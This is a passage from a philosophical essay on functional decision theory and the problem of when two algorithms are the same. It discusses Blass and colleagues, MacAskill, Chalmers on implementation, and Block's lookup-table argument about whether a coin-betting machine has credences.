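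A functionalist who thinks that agents differ only where their behaviour differs would count insertion sort and mergesort as two ways of realising the same thing. But in functional decision theory, a theory of rational choice, the right choice can depend on whether another system is running the same algorithm as the agent. The theory therefore needs a standard for when two systems are running the same algorithm, and such a standard is hard to find.

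### Why no single standard works

The logician Richard Shore asked for a formal definition of "same algorithm" under which programs in different languages can express the same algorithm, and programs that compute the same function can express different algorithms. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no such definition exists.

One of their reasons is that competent people disagree about when two procedures are the same algorithm. Euclid's algorithm finds the largest number that divides two others. The modern version divides and keeps the remainder. Given 48 and 18, it divides 48 by 18, leaving 12, then 18 by 12, leaving 6, then 12 by 6, leaving nothing, so the answer is 6. Euclid subtracted the smaller number from the larger until the two were equal, which takes four subtractions here. The subtraction version is slower, and a child who can't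 divide could carry it out. Yet most mathematicians call both versions the Euclidean algorithm.

The same person may also give different answers for different purposes. Suppose one program has to process the output of another. We could store the whole intermediate result, which is fast but can take a lot of memory, or recompute each character whenever we need it, which saves memory but takes longer. An engineer will regard these as different algorithms when memory is short, but may regard the difference as a detail when there is plenty of memory and time.

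Even if we fix one person and one purpose, there is a problem with transitivity, which requires that if X is the same algorithm as Y, and Y is the same as Z, then X is the same as Z. Blass sorts exam papers by dividing them into small piles, using insertion sort on each pile, and merging the piles. He would divide 40 papers into eight piles of five. With one paper per pile, his method is mergesort, and with a single pile of 40 it is insertion sort. A slightly different pile size hardly seems to make a new algorithm, but enough small changes lead from mergesort to insertion sort.

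This last argument resembles the ancient puzzle about how many grains of sand make a heap. It suggests that a sharp boundary between the same algorithm and a different one would be arbitrary. It doesn't show that all talk of the same algorithm is meaningless, just as the puzzle hasn't persuaded most people that there are no heaps. Blass and colleagues conclude that any useful notion of sameness will suit some more or less specific purpose. For functional decision theory, the purpose is to work out which other systems will do what the agent does.

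### Functional decision theory and the twin

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, introduce the theory with a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her psychological twin. The two sit in separate rooms and can't communicate, and each must cooperate or defect. They know that they reason in the same way. The agent receives these amounts:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
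|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

With the causal rule, the agent reasons that her choice can't affect her twin's and that she gets $1,000 more by defecting, whatever the twin does. The twin reasons likewise, so they both defect and get $1,000 each. A functional decision theorist treats her choice as the output of a fixed mathematical function that her twin is also computing. She cooperates, because she gets $1,000,000 if the function makes them both cooperate and $1,000 if it makes them both defect.

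The evidential rule also favours cooperating here, because cooperating would be evidence that the twin cooperates too. The two theories differ when a correlation has a source other than a shared algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a world where smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer. An agent who follows the evidential rule, at least in its simple form, refrains from smoking because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. A functional decision theorist smokes, because the lesion doesn't compute anything about her decision.

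The relation that matters to her is what Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. If two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. They illustrate this with two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one displays 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048, we can be fairly sure that the other will too, even if they differ in design. But if both calculators are pink, painting one green would not change the other's colour.

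Whether the agent should cooperate depends on q, her credence that the other prisoner computes her function. Assume that if he doesn't, his choice has nothing to do with hers. Compared with defecting, cooperating gains her $999,000 if he computes her function and loses her $1,000 if he doesn't. She should therefore cooperate if 999,000q is greater than 1,000(1 − q), that is, if q is above 0.001.

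With stakes like these, the agent needs only a small credence q that the prisoners share a function. But if there is no fact about whether the other prisoner computes her function, it is unclear what q is a credence in.

### How similar must a twin be?

Yudkowsky and Soares define dependence by the function that two systems compute, so on a literal reading, an agent's twin must have the same input-output function as she does. Suppose the twin differs from her only on one irrelevant input, so that when asked for a number between 1 and 10, she answers 7 and he answers 8. They then compute different functions, and on this reading she should treat his choices as independent of hers, even though he would choose as she does in every dilemma she could face.

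If we instead compared the systems only on the dilemma at hand, each function would consist of a single output, so everything that outputs "cooperate" would compute the same function, including a machine with only one button. Whether the other prisoner counts as a twin would also depend on what the agent herself does. A blog post, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), describes someone who was psychologically identical to you until the dilemma and then defects. If you defect too, you are running the same algorithm, so you should have cooperated. If you cooperate, you are running different algorithms, so you should have defected.

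As a compromise, we could compare the prisoners on a family of relevant problems, but then we must decide which problems are relevant. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, raises the related question of whether an agent who imagines her function giving a different output for this problem may hold fixed its output for another problem. If she may not, she might choose an act now because of the advantages of a different act in a different situation.

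A stricter standard would require the twin to follow the same steps as the agent. Suppose the agent compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and picks the larger, while the twin subtracts one from the other and checks whether the result is positive. They will always make the same choice, but their steps differ, so under this standard she should defect against him. That seems wrong if the point of the theory is to take account of other systems that are bound to choose as she does.

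It isn't even clear what counts as a step. Blass and colleagues describe a program that finds its result by looking up the answers to six yes-or-no questions out of a possible 63, with each answer determining the next question. A second program looks up all 63 answers first and then consults an enormous table. The programs work very differently if each lookup counts as a step, but they do the same thing if the whole calculation counts as one step. Another chain of small changes connects them, because a program can look up any number of the answers in advance.

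Between these extremes, researchers have proposed looser standards. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) defines an algorithm as a set of execution traces, which are records of the steps a program takes as it runs. Two differently written programs can then express the same algorithm if their traces match. The twin who subtracts and the agent who compares still run different algorithms by this standard, unless we leave those operations out of the traces.

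We could also measure how far apart two programs are, instead of looking for a yes-or-no answer. Doubrovinski (2025), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, does this with translators, which are procedures that turn any program into one that computes the same function. Each chain of translators that leads from one program to the other gets a score, which is the length of the shortest description of the most complicated translator in the chain. The distance between the programs is the lowest score of any such chain.

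Doubrovinski proves that two programs for the same function can be arbitrarily far apart. A translator must preserve the function of every program it could receive, which rules out a simple way of connecting any two such programs by easy steps. We could copy the new program into the old one as an inactive comment, one character at a time, and then flip a switch that makes the comment active. But flipping the switch in a program with an unrelated comment would change what that program computes.

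The measure is precise, but a functional decision theorist would have trouble using it. For functions defined on infinitely many inputs, no procedure can compute the distances even approximately, not even one that could look up which programs eventually stop. A translator may also swap mergesort for insertion sort and leave all other programs alone. Its description need only be a little longer than the two programs together, so short programs are always fairly close, however differently they work. The measure also applies only to programs that compute the same function, so it doesn't define a distance to the twin who answers 8 instead of 7.

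### MacAskill's calculators

Whether two systems run exactly the same algorithm may depend on how we interpret them. The philosopher William MacAskill argues this in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) by imagining an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign wherever we would expect none, and none wherever we would expect one. If we enter 5 + 3, the ordinary calculator displays 8 and the foreign one displays −8.

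If the minus sign means the same abroad as it does here, the foreign calculator works out the sum and gives the negative of the answer, so it runs a different algorithm. If people there write positive numbers with a minus sign and negative numbers without one, both calculators run the same algorithm and only the notation differs. MacAskill thinks there are just two physical processes, and no deeper fact about whether they "really" run the same algorithm.

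MacAskill infers that functional decision theory often gives no definite advice. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if she predicts that the agent will take only that box, and nothing if she predicts that the agent will also take an open box containing $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the agent should take only the closed box, because the predictor's model of the agent computes the agent's decision function. MacAskill argues that if it is a matter of interpretation whether the model computes that function, then what the agent should do is also a matter of interpretation.

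MacAskill adds that a predictor needn't model the agent. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, the predictor could do quite well using nationality alone. The link between nationality and choice looks like mere correlation, so a functional decision theorist should apparently take both boxes. But a series of cases could lead gradually from a crude physical cause to a sophisticated predictor, and somewhere in the series the theory's recommendation has to change from two boxes to one. MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny physical difference could matter so much.

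### Translation and inference

Machines A and B differ only on the inside, but the foreign calculator's output looks different from the ordinary one's. Whether the two calculators have the same input-output function therefore depends on what we count as the same output. This is one of the weak points in the argument that beliefs and values differ only where behaviour differs.

In a decision problem, however, something usually settles what an output means. In one comment on MacAskill's critique, an agent outputs "two-box" and her simulation outputs the French "deux boîtes". The agent and the simulation are isomorphic, meaning that we can translate every output of one into an output of the other. The agent can then compare the result when both output "one-box", each in its own language, with the result when both output "two-box". The simulation may also use more electricity or run faster, but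 neither affects how much money is in the box.

The translation isn't arbitrary here, because each output has effects. In the prisoner's dilemma, "cooperate" translates into whichever button makes the other prisoner cooperate, so we can't choose to read his buttons the other way round. The foreign calculator seems open to interpretation because we haven't been told how people use its answers.

This also suggests that the agent doesn't need to know whether the two algorithms are the same. Suppose the other prisoner goes through her reasoning and then presses the opposite button. If she cooperates, he defects and she gets nothing. If she defects, he cooperates and she gets $1,001,000. She should defect, although he shares her reasoning up to the last step. Her choice should depend on what she can infer about his output from hers, whether we describe him as running her algorithm with its output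 reversed or a different algorithm.

Such an inference need not rely on past behaviour. Suppose the agent runs on a program and sits in a red room, while her twin sits in a blue room and runs on the same program, written in a language that swaps capital and small letters. If her program outputs "cooperate" in the red room and treats the two colours alike, we can swap "red" and "blue" throughout the record of its calculation and get a correct calculation for the blue room. Swapping capital and small letters doesn't change what the program does either. So if she cooperates, he does too.

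It is difficult to allow this kind of inference without allowing every kind. A smoker in the lesion example can also infer from her choice that she probably has the lesion. The 2026 post objects that if functional decision theorists rely on such probabilities, their theory becomes a version of the evidential rule. It also considers counting only correlations between algorithms, but replies that we could add to the example an algorithm that detects the lesion, damages the smoker's health and makes her more likely to smoke. Her choice would then be correlated with an algorithm, but she still shouldn't refrain from smoking.

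A functional decision theorist can answer that the added algorithm computes whether there is a lesion, not what the smoker will decide. The twin's output follows from the mathematics of her decision function alone, but the added algorithm's output does not. This answer works well for programs whose code we know but helps much less with people. If your brother reasons rather like you, you can't prove what he will choose from what you choose, and can only judge how alike you are. Nobody in the exchange gives a general answer to the post's question of what, apart from correlation, could ground that judgement.

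Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of MacAskill's critique, suggests how similarity could come in degrees. Suppose 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and the tale is part of why you take both boxes. If you imagine yourself choosing otherwise, you should perhaps imagine those Scots choosing otherwise too. A prediction based on nationality would then depend only slightly on your decision, maybe too little to change what you should do. Demski also points out that the recommendations of expected utility theory can change suddenly. When one option is worth 0.999 and another is worth 1, a small change can reverse the choice, and nobody objects to that. So a sharp change in what the agent should do doesn't require a sharp boundary between predictors and lesions.

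### Dependence as the agent's own judgement

Demski accepts that he has no satisfactory account of what would happen if an algorithm had a different output. But he thinks we could treat such claims as subjective. A Bayesian, who represents beliefs by probabilities, already accepts that different agents may describe the same decision problem with different probabilities. Agents could also differ about which other systems depend on their decisions. Demski concedes that the extra indeterminacy is still a drawback.

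This reply fits a functionalist view of agents better than one might expect. An agent who thinks her twin's choice depends on hers cooperates, and one who doesn't think so defects, so the judgement shows up in behaviour as a credence does. But we can check a credence in rain against the weather, and we can't check this judgement against the outcome in the same way. If both prisoners cooperate, the result is the same whether one choice depended on the other or the two merely happened to agree. Knowing that she holds the judgement doesn't help an agent find out whether it is right.

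Schwarz, who reviewed the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares for a journal, objects instead that the agent must suppose that a mathematical function has an output it doesn't have, which is as impossible as a largest prime number. When mathematicians suppose something impossible in order to refute it, they accept whatever follows, even a contradiction. If the agent did the same, she could conclude that the closed box would contain $1,000,000, that it would be empty, and that it would contain a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that there is no good theory of such suppositions, but they consider the problem technical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about unproven claims that may turn out to be contradictory.

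Schwarz asks why the agent doesn't instead suppose something possible, such as that she is the kind of agent who cooperates in this dilemma. This supposition involves no impossible mathematics, and it appeals to functionalists because it concerns her dispositions. But we still have to compare the two systems to decide whether her twin would be different if she were. If we imagine changing only her, he stays the same and she should defect. She should cooperate only if we imagine changing whatever makes them alike, and then we must decide how much of him changes with her.

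A commenter on the 2026 post disputes the claim that there is no fact about when two algorithms are the same. The commenter thinks the two calculators run one algorithm with different labels, and that the philosopher David Chalmers's account of implementation could in principle settle such cases. Chalmers developed it to answer an argument that is a problem for more than functional decision theory.

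### Does a rock run every algorithm?

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule that determines which state comes next. By his argument, a rock implements an automaton that alternates between On and Off. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so we can give its states in four successive minutes different labels, r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄. If we define "On" as "r₁ or r₃" and "Off" as "r₂ or r₄", the rock goes from On to Off to On to Off, just as the automaton does.

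With a different grouping, the same four minutes could be four steps of mergesort. Rocks have no keyboards or screens, so Putnam treated automata with inputs and outputs separately. He argued that any object with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton that would produce those outputs from those inputs, whatever happens inside the object. He concluded that if functionalism were correct, it would imply behaviourism.

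People who already think that beliefs and values differ only where behaviour differs may not mind this conclusion. But it would make a Ramsey sentence's requirement that inner states exist trivial to meet. It would also be awkward for functional decision theory, because if a rock computes an agent's decision function, she must imagine the rock behaving differently whenever she considers another choice. MacAskill makes a similar point about the American economy, which might happen to be isomorphic to her algorithm in some respect. Demski agrees that a satisfactory account of computation must not have this consequence.

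Chalmers replied in "Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?" (1996) that an automaton's rule also covers states and inputs that never occur. A physical system implements the rule only if it would go into the right next state from any of the corresponding states, given any of the inputs. Putnam's grouping covers only what the rock did in those four minutes. If a cloud had cooled the rock in the second minute, the rock would have been in a state that is neither On nor Off.

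Chalmers also showed that this requirement alone is weaker than it looks, because a rock meets it for any automaton without inputs if the rock contains a clock and a dial. The clock can be anything that passes reliably through its states whatever else happens, and the dial can be anything that could have been in any of many positions and stays where it is. We can match the dial's actual position with one run of the automaton and its other positions with runs that start from other states.

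Inputs don't solve the problem either, if the system keeps a record of them. Suppose a device buys the same tickets as machine A and remembers the whole series of tosses. After any possible series, including those that never happen, we can label the device's state with the counts machine A would have after the same tosses. Each further toss changes the label just as it would change machine A's counts, and the purchases match. So the device implements machine A's automaton, even if it never counts anything.

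Chalmers therefore required more structure. In his combinatorial-state automaton, each state consists of several values, like machine A's two counts. To implement one, a physical system must have a separate part for each value in the state, and each part must change as the rule requires for every possible combination of values and inputs. An automaton with ten parts that can each take ten values has ten billion possible states, and the system must behave correctly in all of them. A rock doesn't have ten parts that affect each other in this way. June Ku has since used this account in a proposal for inferring people's values from their brains.

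This rules out rocks and most accidental matches, and it makes it an objective question whether a given system implements a given automaton. But it doesn't settle which automaton we should ask about. A computer that runs mergesort implements a detailed automaton with a part for every memory cell, and also many simpler ones that group the cells together. Two computers can share a simple automaton but not a detailed one, so we still have to choose between a loose and a strict standard for twins when we choose the automaton. The account also doesn't measure how similar two different automata are, which an agent would need to know about a brother or an imperfect predictor.

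The suggestion in the comment on the 2026 post is right if the two calculators have the same parts and differ only in which mark on the display stands for a negative number. If the foreign calculator has an extra part that reverses the sign, it implements an automaton that the ordinary one doesn't, and an engineer could discover this by opening it. The account doesn't determine what the minus sign means, but an agent who knows how the parts work doesn't need to know its meaning to predict either display from the other.

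Machines A and B show how strict the requirement of separate parts can be. None of machine B's registers corresponds to machine A's count of heads. Its stored power of 10 is about 3.16 both before the first toss and after one head in two tosses. So machine B doesn't implement machine A's automaton if each of A's registers has to match one of B's. If we treat everything a machine stores as a single state, the two implement the same automaton, because the power of 10 and the number of tosses together determine the number of heads.

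The looser description is the useful one for a functional decision theorist, because anyone who knows the translation can work out every purchase machine B makes from machine A's purchases, even though only their toss registers match. Repairing machine B requires the stricter description.

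## An agent that is only a lookup table

Machines A and B store different numbers, but in both machines the tosses change a stored number and that number causes the purchases. An engineer could also build a coin bettor, machine T, that never calculates anything. T keeps a list of the tosses in order and has a table with an entry, either "buy" or "decline", for each possible combination of list and price. When someone offers a ticket, T finds the entry for its current list and the ticket's price and carries it out.

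Suppose the table covers up to 20 tosses. There is one list with no tosses, two with one toss, four with two, and so on up to 1,048,576 with 20, which makes 2,097,151 lists altogether. If prices go up in steps of 0.01 from 0.00 to 1.00, each list needs 101 entries, so the table has 211,812,251 entries. At one bit per entry, the table takes up about 26 megabytes and would fit on a phone, while Machine A does the same job with two counts.

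The engineer can fill in the table by running machine A on every list and copying down what it does. After heads, heads, tails, heads, machine A buys at 0.66 and declines at 0.67, so the table gets 67 entries of "buy" followed by 34 of "decline". The table repeats these entries for each of the three other orders of 3 heads and 1 tail. The entries for 10 heads in 20 tosses appear 184,756 times, once for each order.

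If both machines switch off at the 21st coin toss, they have the same input-output function. But it is much less clear that machine T has a credence of 2/3 in heads after those four tosses, or any credence at all.

### A list of every sensible conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block uses a far larger table to argue that it matters how a system produces its behaviour. He imagines programmers who list every conversation that people could type in an hour and in which one party always responds sensibly. To keep the responses consistent, they might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations in the list that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the interrogator replies, it picks a conversation that begins with all three sentences and types the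 fourth, and so on.

This machine would pass an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". By intelligence he means having thought or reason, not cleverness. If the machine makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the information processing behind it, a thesis he calls psychologism.

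Older objections to behaviourism worked better for pain than for intelligence. Hilary Putnam had imagined people who feel pain but never show it, and we can just as easily imagine people who only pretend to be in pain. It is harder to imagine something unintelligent that perfectly pretends to be intelligent. The pretence seems to require intelligence, but Block's machine was meant to show that it doesn't.

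Block compares the machine with Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, with black against one and white against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves in the other game. Jones's play looks brilliant until we learn his method. Block thinks the machine's real problem is its elementary processing rather than the copying, because a machine with the same list would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by cosmic accident.

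Psychologism doesn't require other minds to work like ours. Suppose Martians write for our journals and enjoy our films, and psychologists then discover that the Martians process information very differently from us. Block says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason. He denies intelligence only to systems that produce sensible behaviour in certain ways.

The list would have more entries than there are particles in the universe. Block roughly estimates that there are 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation has about 100 sentences, which makes 10^1500 conversations. He replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. Machine T doesn't need this defence, because we could build it with current technology.

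However, we can't simply apply Block's verdict to machine T. His machine seems mindless compared with a person, whose processing is much richer. Machine A keeps two counts and divides, which is hardly thought either. If a lack of richness rules out credences, it probably rules them out for both A and T. To distinguish them, we need to go back to the definition of a credence.

### Where the table breaks the argument

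Machine T illustrates a weak point in the argument that beliefs and values are no finer than behaviour. Two machines can have the same inputs and outputs even if only one has the inner states that a Ramsey sentence requires. For comparison, the sentence "There is a courier who collects every parcel in Leeds and delivers it in York" names no courier and otherwise describes only where parcels start and finish. But it could be true on one day and false on another with identical parcel records, if two couriers shared the work on the second day. In the same way, the Ramsey sentence could be true of machine A and false of machine T.

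So two views that agree about machines A and B can disagree about machine T. According to Ramsey-Lewis functionalism, a system has no beliefs if none of its states plays the role of belief. According to pure input-output individuation, systems with the same input-output function have the same beliefs and values, whatever is inside them. Block's example is an objection to the second view, but someone who holds the first can accept it. Block finds it plausible that intelligence consists in having beliefs, desires and similar states that change in certain ways in response to one another and to the senses. He says his machine has no mental states.

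Block thinks his lookup-table machine makes trouble for functionalism indirectly. Some functionalists accept that a human body operated by a crowd of tiny people would have a mind if the people were organised so that their states had the same causes and effects as our mental states. They sometimes defend this by arguing that an inner difference can't matter if it makes no difference to actual or possible behaviour. If Block is right about his machine, that principle is false and they need another argument.

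### Denying that the table is an agent

A defender of the view that beliefs and values differ only where behaviour differs could restrict it to agents and deny that machine T is one. Machine T would then have no beliefs to compare with machine A's. The restricted view would be weaker, because behaviour alone would no longer determine whether a system has beliefs. But it would still imply that two agents with the same input-output function have the same beliefs and values, so it would apply to cases like Anna and Ben, who are clearly both agents.

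The restriction needs a reason, though. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested one at a conference in 1978, in response to an early version of Block's paper. We could count a system as intelligent only if it responds sensibly without an exponential explosion, in which each extra step multiplies the resources the system needs. Machine T's table doubles in size with every toss. For 100 tosses it would need about 2.5 × 10^30 lists, whereas machine A would need only two counts, each with at most three digits.

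Block replies that this condition is about internal processing, so it concedes his main point. He also thinks it is ambiguous, because it could require a system either to postpone combinatorial explosion for long enough or to avoid it altogether. His own machine, or a variant of it, might meet the weaker requirement, and machine T certainly does, since its table for 20 tosses fits on a phone. People may not meet the stronger one, because our brains may also use methods that would become unmanageable for long enough tasks.

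The condition would also let through some suspicious devices. Block describes a computer that predicts what you would do by calculating the paths of all the particles in your body. It could control a robot that did philosophy exactly as you do, and it would avoid a combinatorial explosion because it would only have to solve the same equations repeatedly. He doubts that the computer would be thinking, but admits he has only sketched the case for this.

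*Behaviorism and psychologism: Why Block's argument against behaviorism is unsound* holds that Block's machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. The machine might get some questions wrong, such as one about this morning's news. Block's answer to that example is that the programmers could imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for 25 years. Even if the paper's argument works for conversation, it doesn't help with machine T, because T makes every purchase that machine A makes.

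### Granting the table credences

The alternative is to say that machine T does have a credence of 2/3, because "credence" and "utility" describe what a whole system is disposed to do. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses two families of theories that support this. According to dispositionalists such as Robert Stalnaker, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if it and your other beliefs were true. According to interpretationists, to have beliefs and desires is to behave in a way that an interpreter could make sense of as rational. Neither family requires the system to have a particular internal structure.

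A stricter dispositionalist may include dispositions to form other mental states or to have conscious experiences, and a stricter interpretationist may add background conditions that a table would fail. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also quote a 2011 estimate that most philosophers of mind probably favour some kind of representationalism, according to which beliefs depend much more on what is inside the head. So anyone who grants machine T credences is probably in a minority.

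In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes a method of prediction he calls the intentional stance. We treat a system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to want and what it ought to believe given what it has encountered, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. He holds that any system whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

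The method works because it skips so much detail. Suppose someone phones Mrs Gardner to say he is coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up some wine. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. A Martian who could predict events only by tracking particles would need to follow the car through every junction, and would have no idea how the eavesdropper predicted its arrival.

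We could also say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett doesn't count the lectern as a believer because we learn nothing new from this description. But someone who has never opened Machine T can predict all 211,812,251 of its entries by assuming that it wants money and follows Laplace's rule.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, makes the idea more precise with pictures made of 900 black and white dots. We can always transmit a picture by listing every dot, which takes 900 bits. If the picture shows five black bars with a few stray dots, we can use fewer bits by describing the bars and listing the exceptions. On this account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list. Machine T's table is a full list of its behaviour, and the rule "buy if the price is below (h + 1)/(n + 2)" replaces the whole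 table with one line. So Laplace's credence describes a real pattern in machine T's behaviour, and machine A's behaviour has the same pattern.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the pattern in behaviour also appears among structures in the brain. Dennett answers that a pattern in behaviour needn't come from a matching pattern inside. Birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics, although nothing in a wing represents them.

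Dennett also accepts that one system can show two real patterns at once. He imagines two people who interpret the same device as two different Turing machines (simple abstract computers). They agree about everything it will do but disagree about which outputs are errors. Dennett says the question of which machine it really is has no answer. Suppose machine T's entry at 0.40 after heads, heads, tails, heads is "decline", where machine A would buy. We could call the entry a misprint, or say that machine T dislikes that one ticket. The first description is simpler, but on Dennett's view no hidden fact makes it the true one.

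### The queen that comes out early

In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) quotes Dennett's example of a belief that matches no part of a system. A programmer said of a rival's chess program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because opponents could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. But no line of the program stated such an aim, and the program never produced one while running.

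Cummins explains how this could happen. Suppose the program considers its pieces from least to most valuable, and moves on to the next piece only if it finds no acceptable move. Suppose it also gives high scores to aggressive moves, which are rare early in a game. It will then reject most early moves by lesser pieces and soon get to the queen.

Cummins agrees that such a program in some sense contains information about bringing out the queen, but he denies that this amounts to a belief. Even if the program had an instruction to bring the queen out early, it would only be executing it, much as a rubber band executes the rule "if pulled, then stretch". He holds that a belief requires a representation that the system can use as a premise in reasoning and that can be assessed against evidence.

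Machine T's entries fail this test, because the machine only executes them and no toss changes them. Its list of tosses represents past tosses, not how likely heads is next time. Machine A's fraction comes closer to a belief, because it changes with the tosses and the machine compares it with the price, although a single comparison isn't much reasoning. Cummins therefore gives a principled reason for treating the machines differently, but that reason depends on what happens inside them.

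His objection is weaker against someone who uses "credence" only to describe choices. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that even a habit can reliably maximise expected utility, and an entry in a table could too.

### How much a credence has to do

Machine T may have the required inner states after all. The three-line toy theory needed a state x that results from seeing mostly heads, a state y that results from switching the machine on, and a purchase that results from both. We can take x to be the state of having a list of tosses whose table entry at 0.50 is "buy", and y to be the running of the lookup routine. Seeing mostly heads puts machine T in x, and if it hadn't been in x, it would have declined a ticket at 0.50. So x affects the purchase, and the Ramsey sentence is true of machine T.

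One can object that x is an artificial collection of states. When machine T buys at 0.60 after heads, heads, tails, heads, a single memory entry causes the purchase. The entries for the other three orders are stored elsewhere and play no part in it. In machine A, by contrast, all four orders lead to the same pair of counts. If we accept Elliott's requirement that numbers should represent natural relations, we may want to exclude collections like x.

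But we can turn machine T into machine A in three steps, none of which crosses an obvious line between the two. First we replace the 101 entries for each list with one number, the credence, and add a routine that compares it with the price. The new machine still looks everything up, but it now has a credence if machine A has one. The old entries already encoded that number to within 0.01, since a run of 67 "buy" entries, for example, shows the price at which purchases stop. Next we merge all the lists that have the same number of heads and tosses, which reduces 2,097,151 rows to 231. Finally we replace the 231 rows with Laplace's formula. The machine makes the same purchases after each step, at every price on the scale.

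The size of the table doesn't distinguish a lookup table from an agent that stores credences either, because a system can store its credences explicitly and still be mostly an enormous table. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* considers a robot with credences about 50 logically independent propositions. In general, the robot would have to store a probability for each of the 2^50 combinations of true and false, which is over a thousand trillion numbers. It would need only 50 numbers if the propositions were also probabilistically independent.

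A more demanding theory would require beliefs and desires to vary separately. Suppose both machines have a ten-position dial that sets how much a loss matters compared with a gain. Machine A can use the same fraction at every setting. Machine T needs ten tables, with about 2.1 billion entries in all. If Machine T stores the list of tosses and the dial setting in separate places, an engineer can change either one alone, and the purchases will change as the theory predicts. Machine T then has one part that works like a belief and another that works like a desire.

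If machine T instead stores a single number that marks its place among the 2.1 billion entries, it has no separate part for the tosses or for the dial setting. This version has no separate belief and desire unless we allow them to be overlapping features of one number. So some lookup tables have inner states of the right kind, on a fairly strict reading of the role, and some don't. To tell which, a role functionalist has to find out how the particular table keeps its place.

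### Counting more as behaviour

Machines A and T match because we count only tosses and offers as inputs and only purchases as outputs. If we count more inputs and outputs, the machines no longer match, and a defender of input-output individuation can say that machine T was never a counterexample.

Response time is the simplest addition. Machine A has to divide, and machine T has to find an entry, so one will probably answer sooner than the other. In Cummins's example of appliance repair, an expert follows the rule "if it doesn't start, check the plug". A novice knows only that unplugged appliances don't start, and has to infer what to check. Even if both check the plug, Cummins expects the novice to be slower and to make different kinds of errors.

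Limiting memory can also make the machines behave differently. With ten bits of working memory, machine A can store two counts of up to 31 each, but machine T can tell apart only 1,024 lists, which covers nine tosses. The machines would also behave differently on a 21st toss if we removed the switches that turn them off, because machine A would carry on while machine T would have no entry.

Block considers a similar objection, that his machine can pass only tests up to a fixed length, whereas people seem able to go on talking indefinitely. He points out that people die, and that few could pass a test that lasted 90 years. One could reply that people would go on if they had unlimited memory and never got bored or distracted. Block accepts that we may have this idealised capacity and that his machine lacks it, but we can't describe it without distinguishing memory from motivation and from the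 mechanisms that process language. Similarly, in the case of the coin bettors, we know that extra memory gives machine A larger counters and machine T blank rows only because we know what each machine uses its memory for.

The two machines also respond differently to damage. If a fault flips one entry in machine T's table, T might decline a ticket at 0.40 after heads, heads, tails, heads, but still buy at 0.39 and 0.41. If a fault in machine A changes its count of heads from 3 to 2, its credence falls to 1/2, so it declines every ticket priced at 0.50 or more, and the missing head affects its later purchases too.

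These differences don't all help the defender in the same way, because an engineer could remove some of them. The engineer could add a delay to each of machine T's entries to match machine A's response times, and could make the table about a thousand times larger to match A over 30 tosses instead of 20. Block argues that we could in principle extend the method to a whole human body. An intelligent being could have eyes like film cameras, which send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. There are only finitely many such series of a given length, and a table could pair each one with a movement. So adding more signals from outside and more outward responses doesn't solve the original problem, because a larger table can match those too.

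Damage is harder to match, because it acts on the parts themselves. We could give machine T a dummy counter and extra entries for what machine A would do if its own counter failed, but machine T's other parts could still fail in their own ways. If we count every possible fault as an input, and heat and electricity use as outputs, no table will match machine A, and almost nothing else will either. The claim that agents with the same input-output function have the same beliefs would then apply only to agents built almost identically, and hardly anyone would deny it. The claim would also no longer imply that machines A and B have the same credence, because a fault in a stored power of 10 has different effects from a fault in a count.

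The claim is informative only if we have a reason to count some things as behaviour and not others. Decision theory suggests counting evidence, offers and choices, and on that basis machine T has the same credence as machine A. Ascribing that credence to T causes no problems when we only want to predict its bets. But T treats four different orders of heads and tails alike because an engineer copied the same entries into four places, so its credence is a poor explanation of why it does so.

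## Inferring beliefs and values from imperfect behaviour

The coin bettors, Anna and Ben, and Sleeping Beauty are ideal agents in the sense that they do exactly what their credences, utilities and decision rules recommend. People are imperfect because they forget things, miscalculate and give in to temptation. An odd choice could come from an odd belief, an odd desire or a mistake, and anyone inferring a person's beliefs and values from their behaviour has to decide which.

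### Karl and the interpreter

In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows all the physical facts about a man called Karl and wants to work out what Karl believes and desires. The facts include how Karl's body and brain work, what has happened to him and what he would have done in other circumstances, but none are described in mental terms. The interpreter may know that Karl's arm went up at noon, but not that he was greeting a friend.

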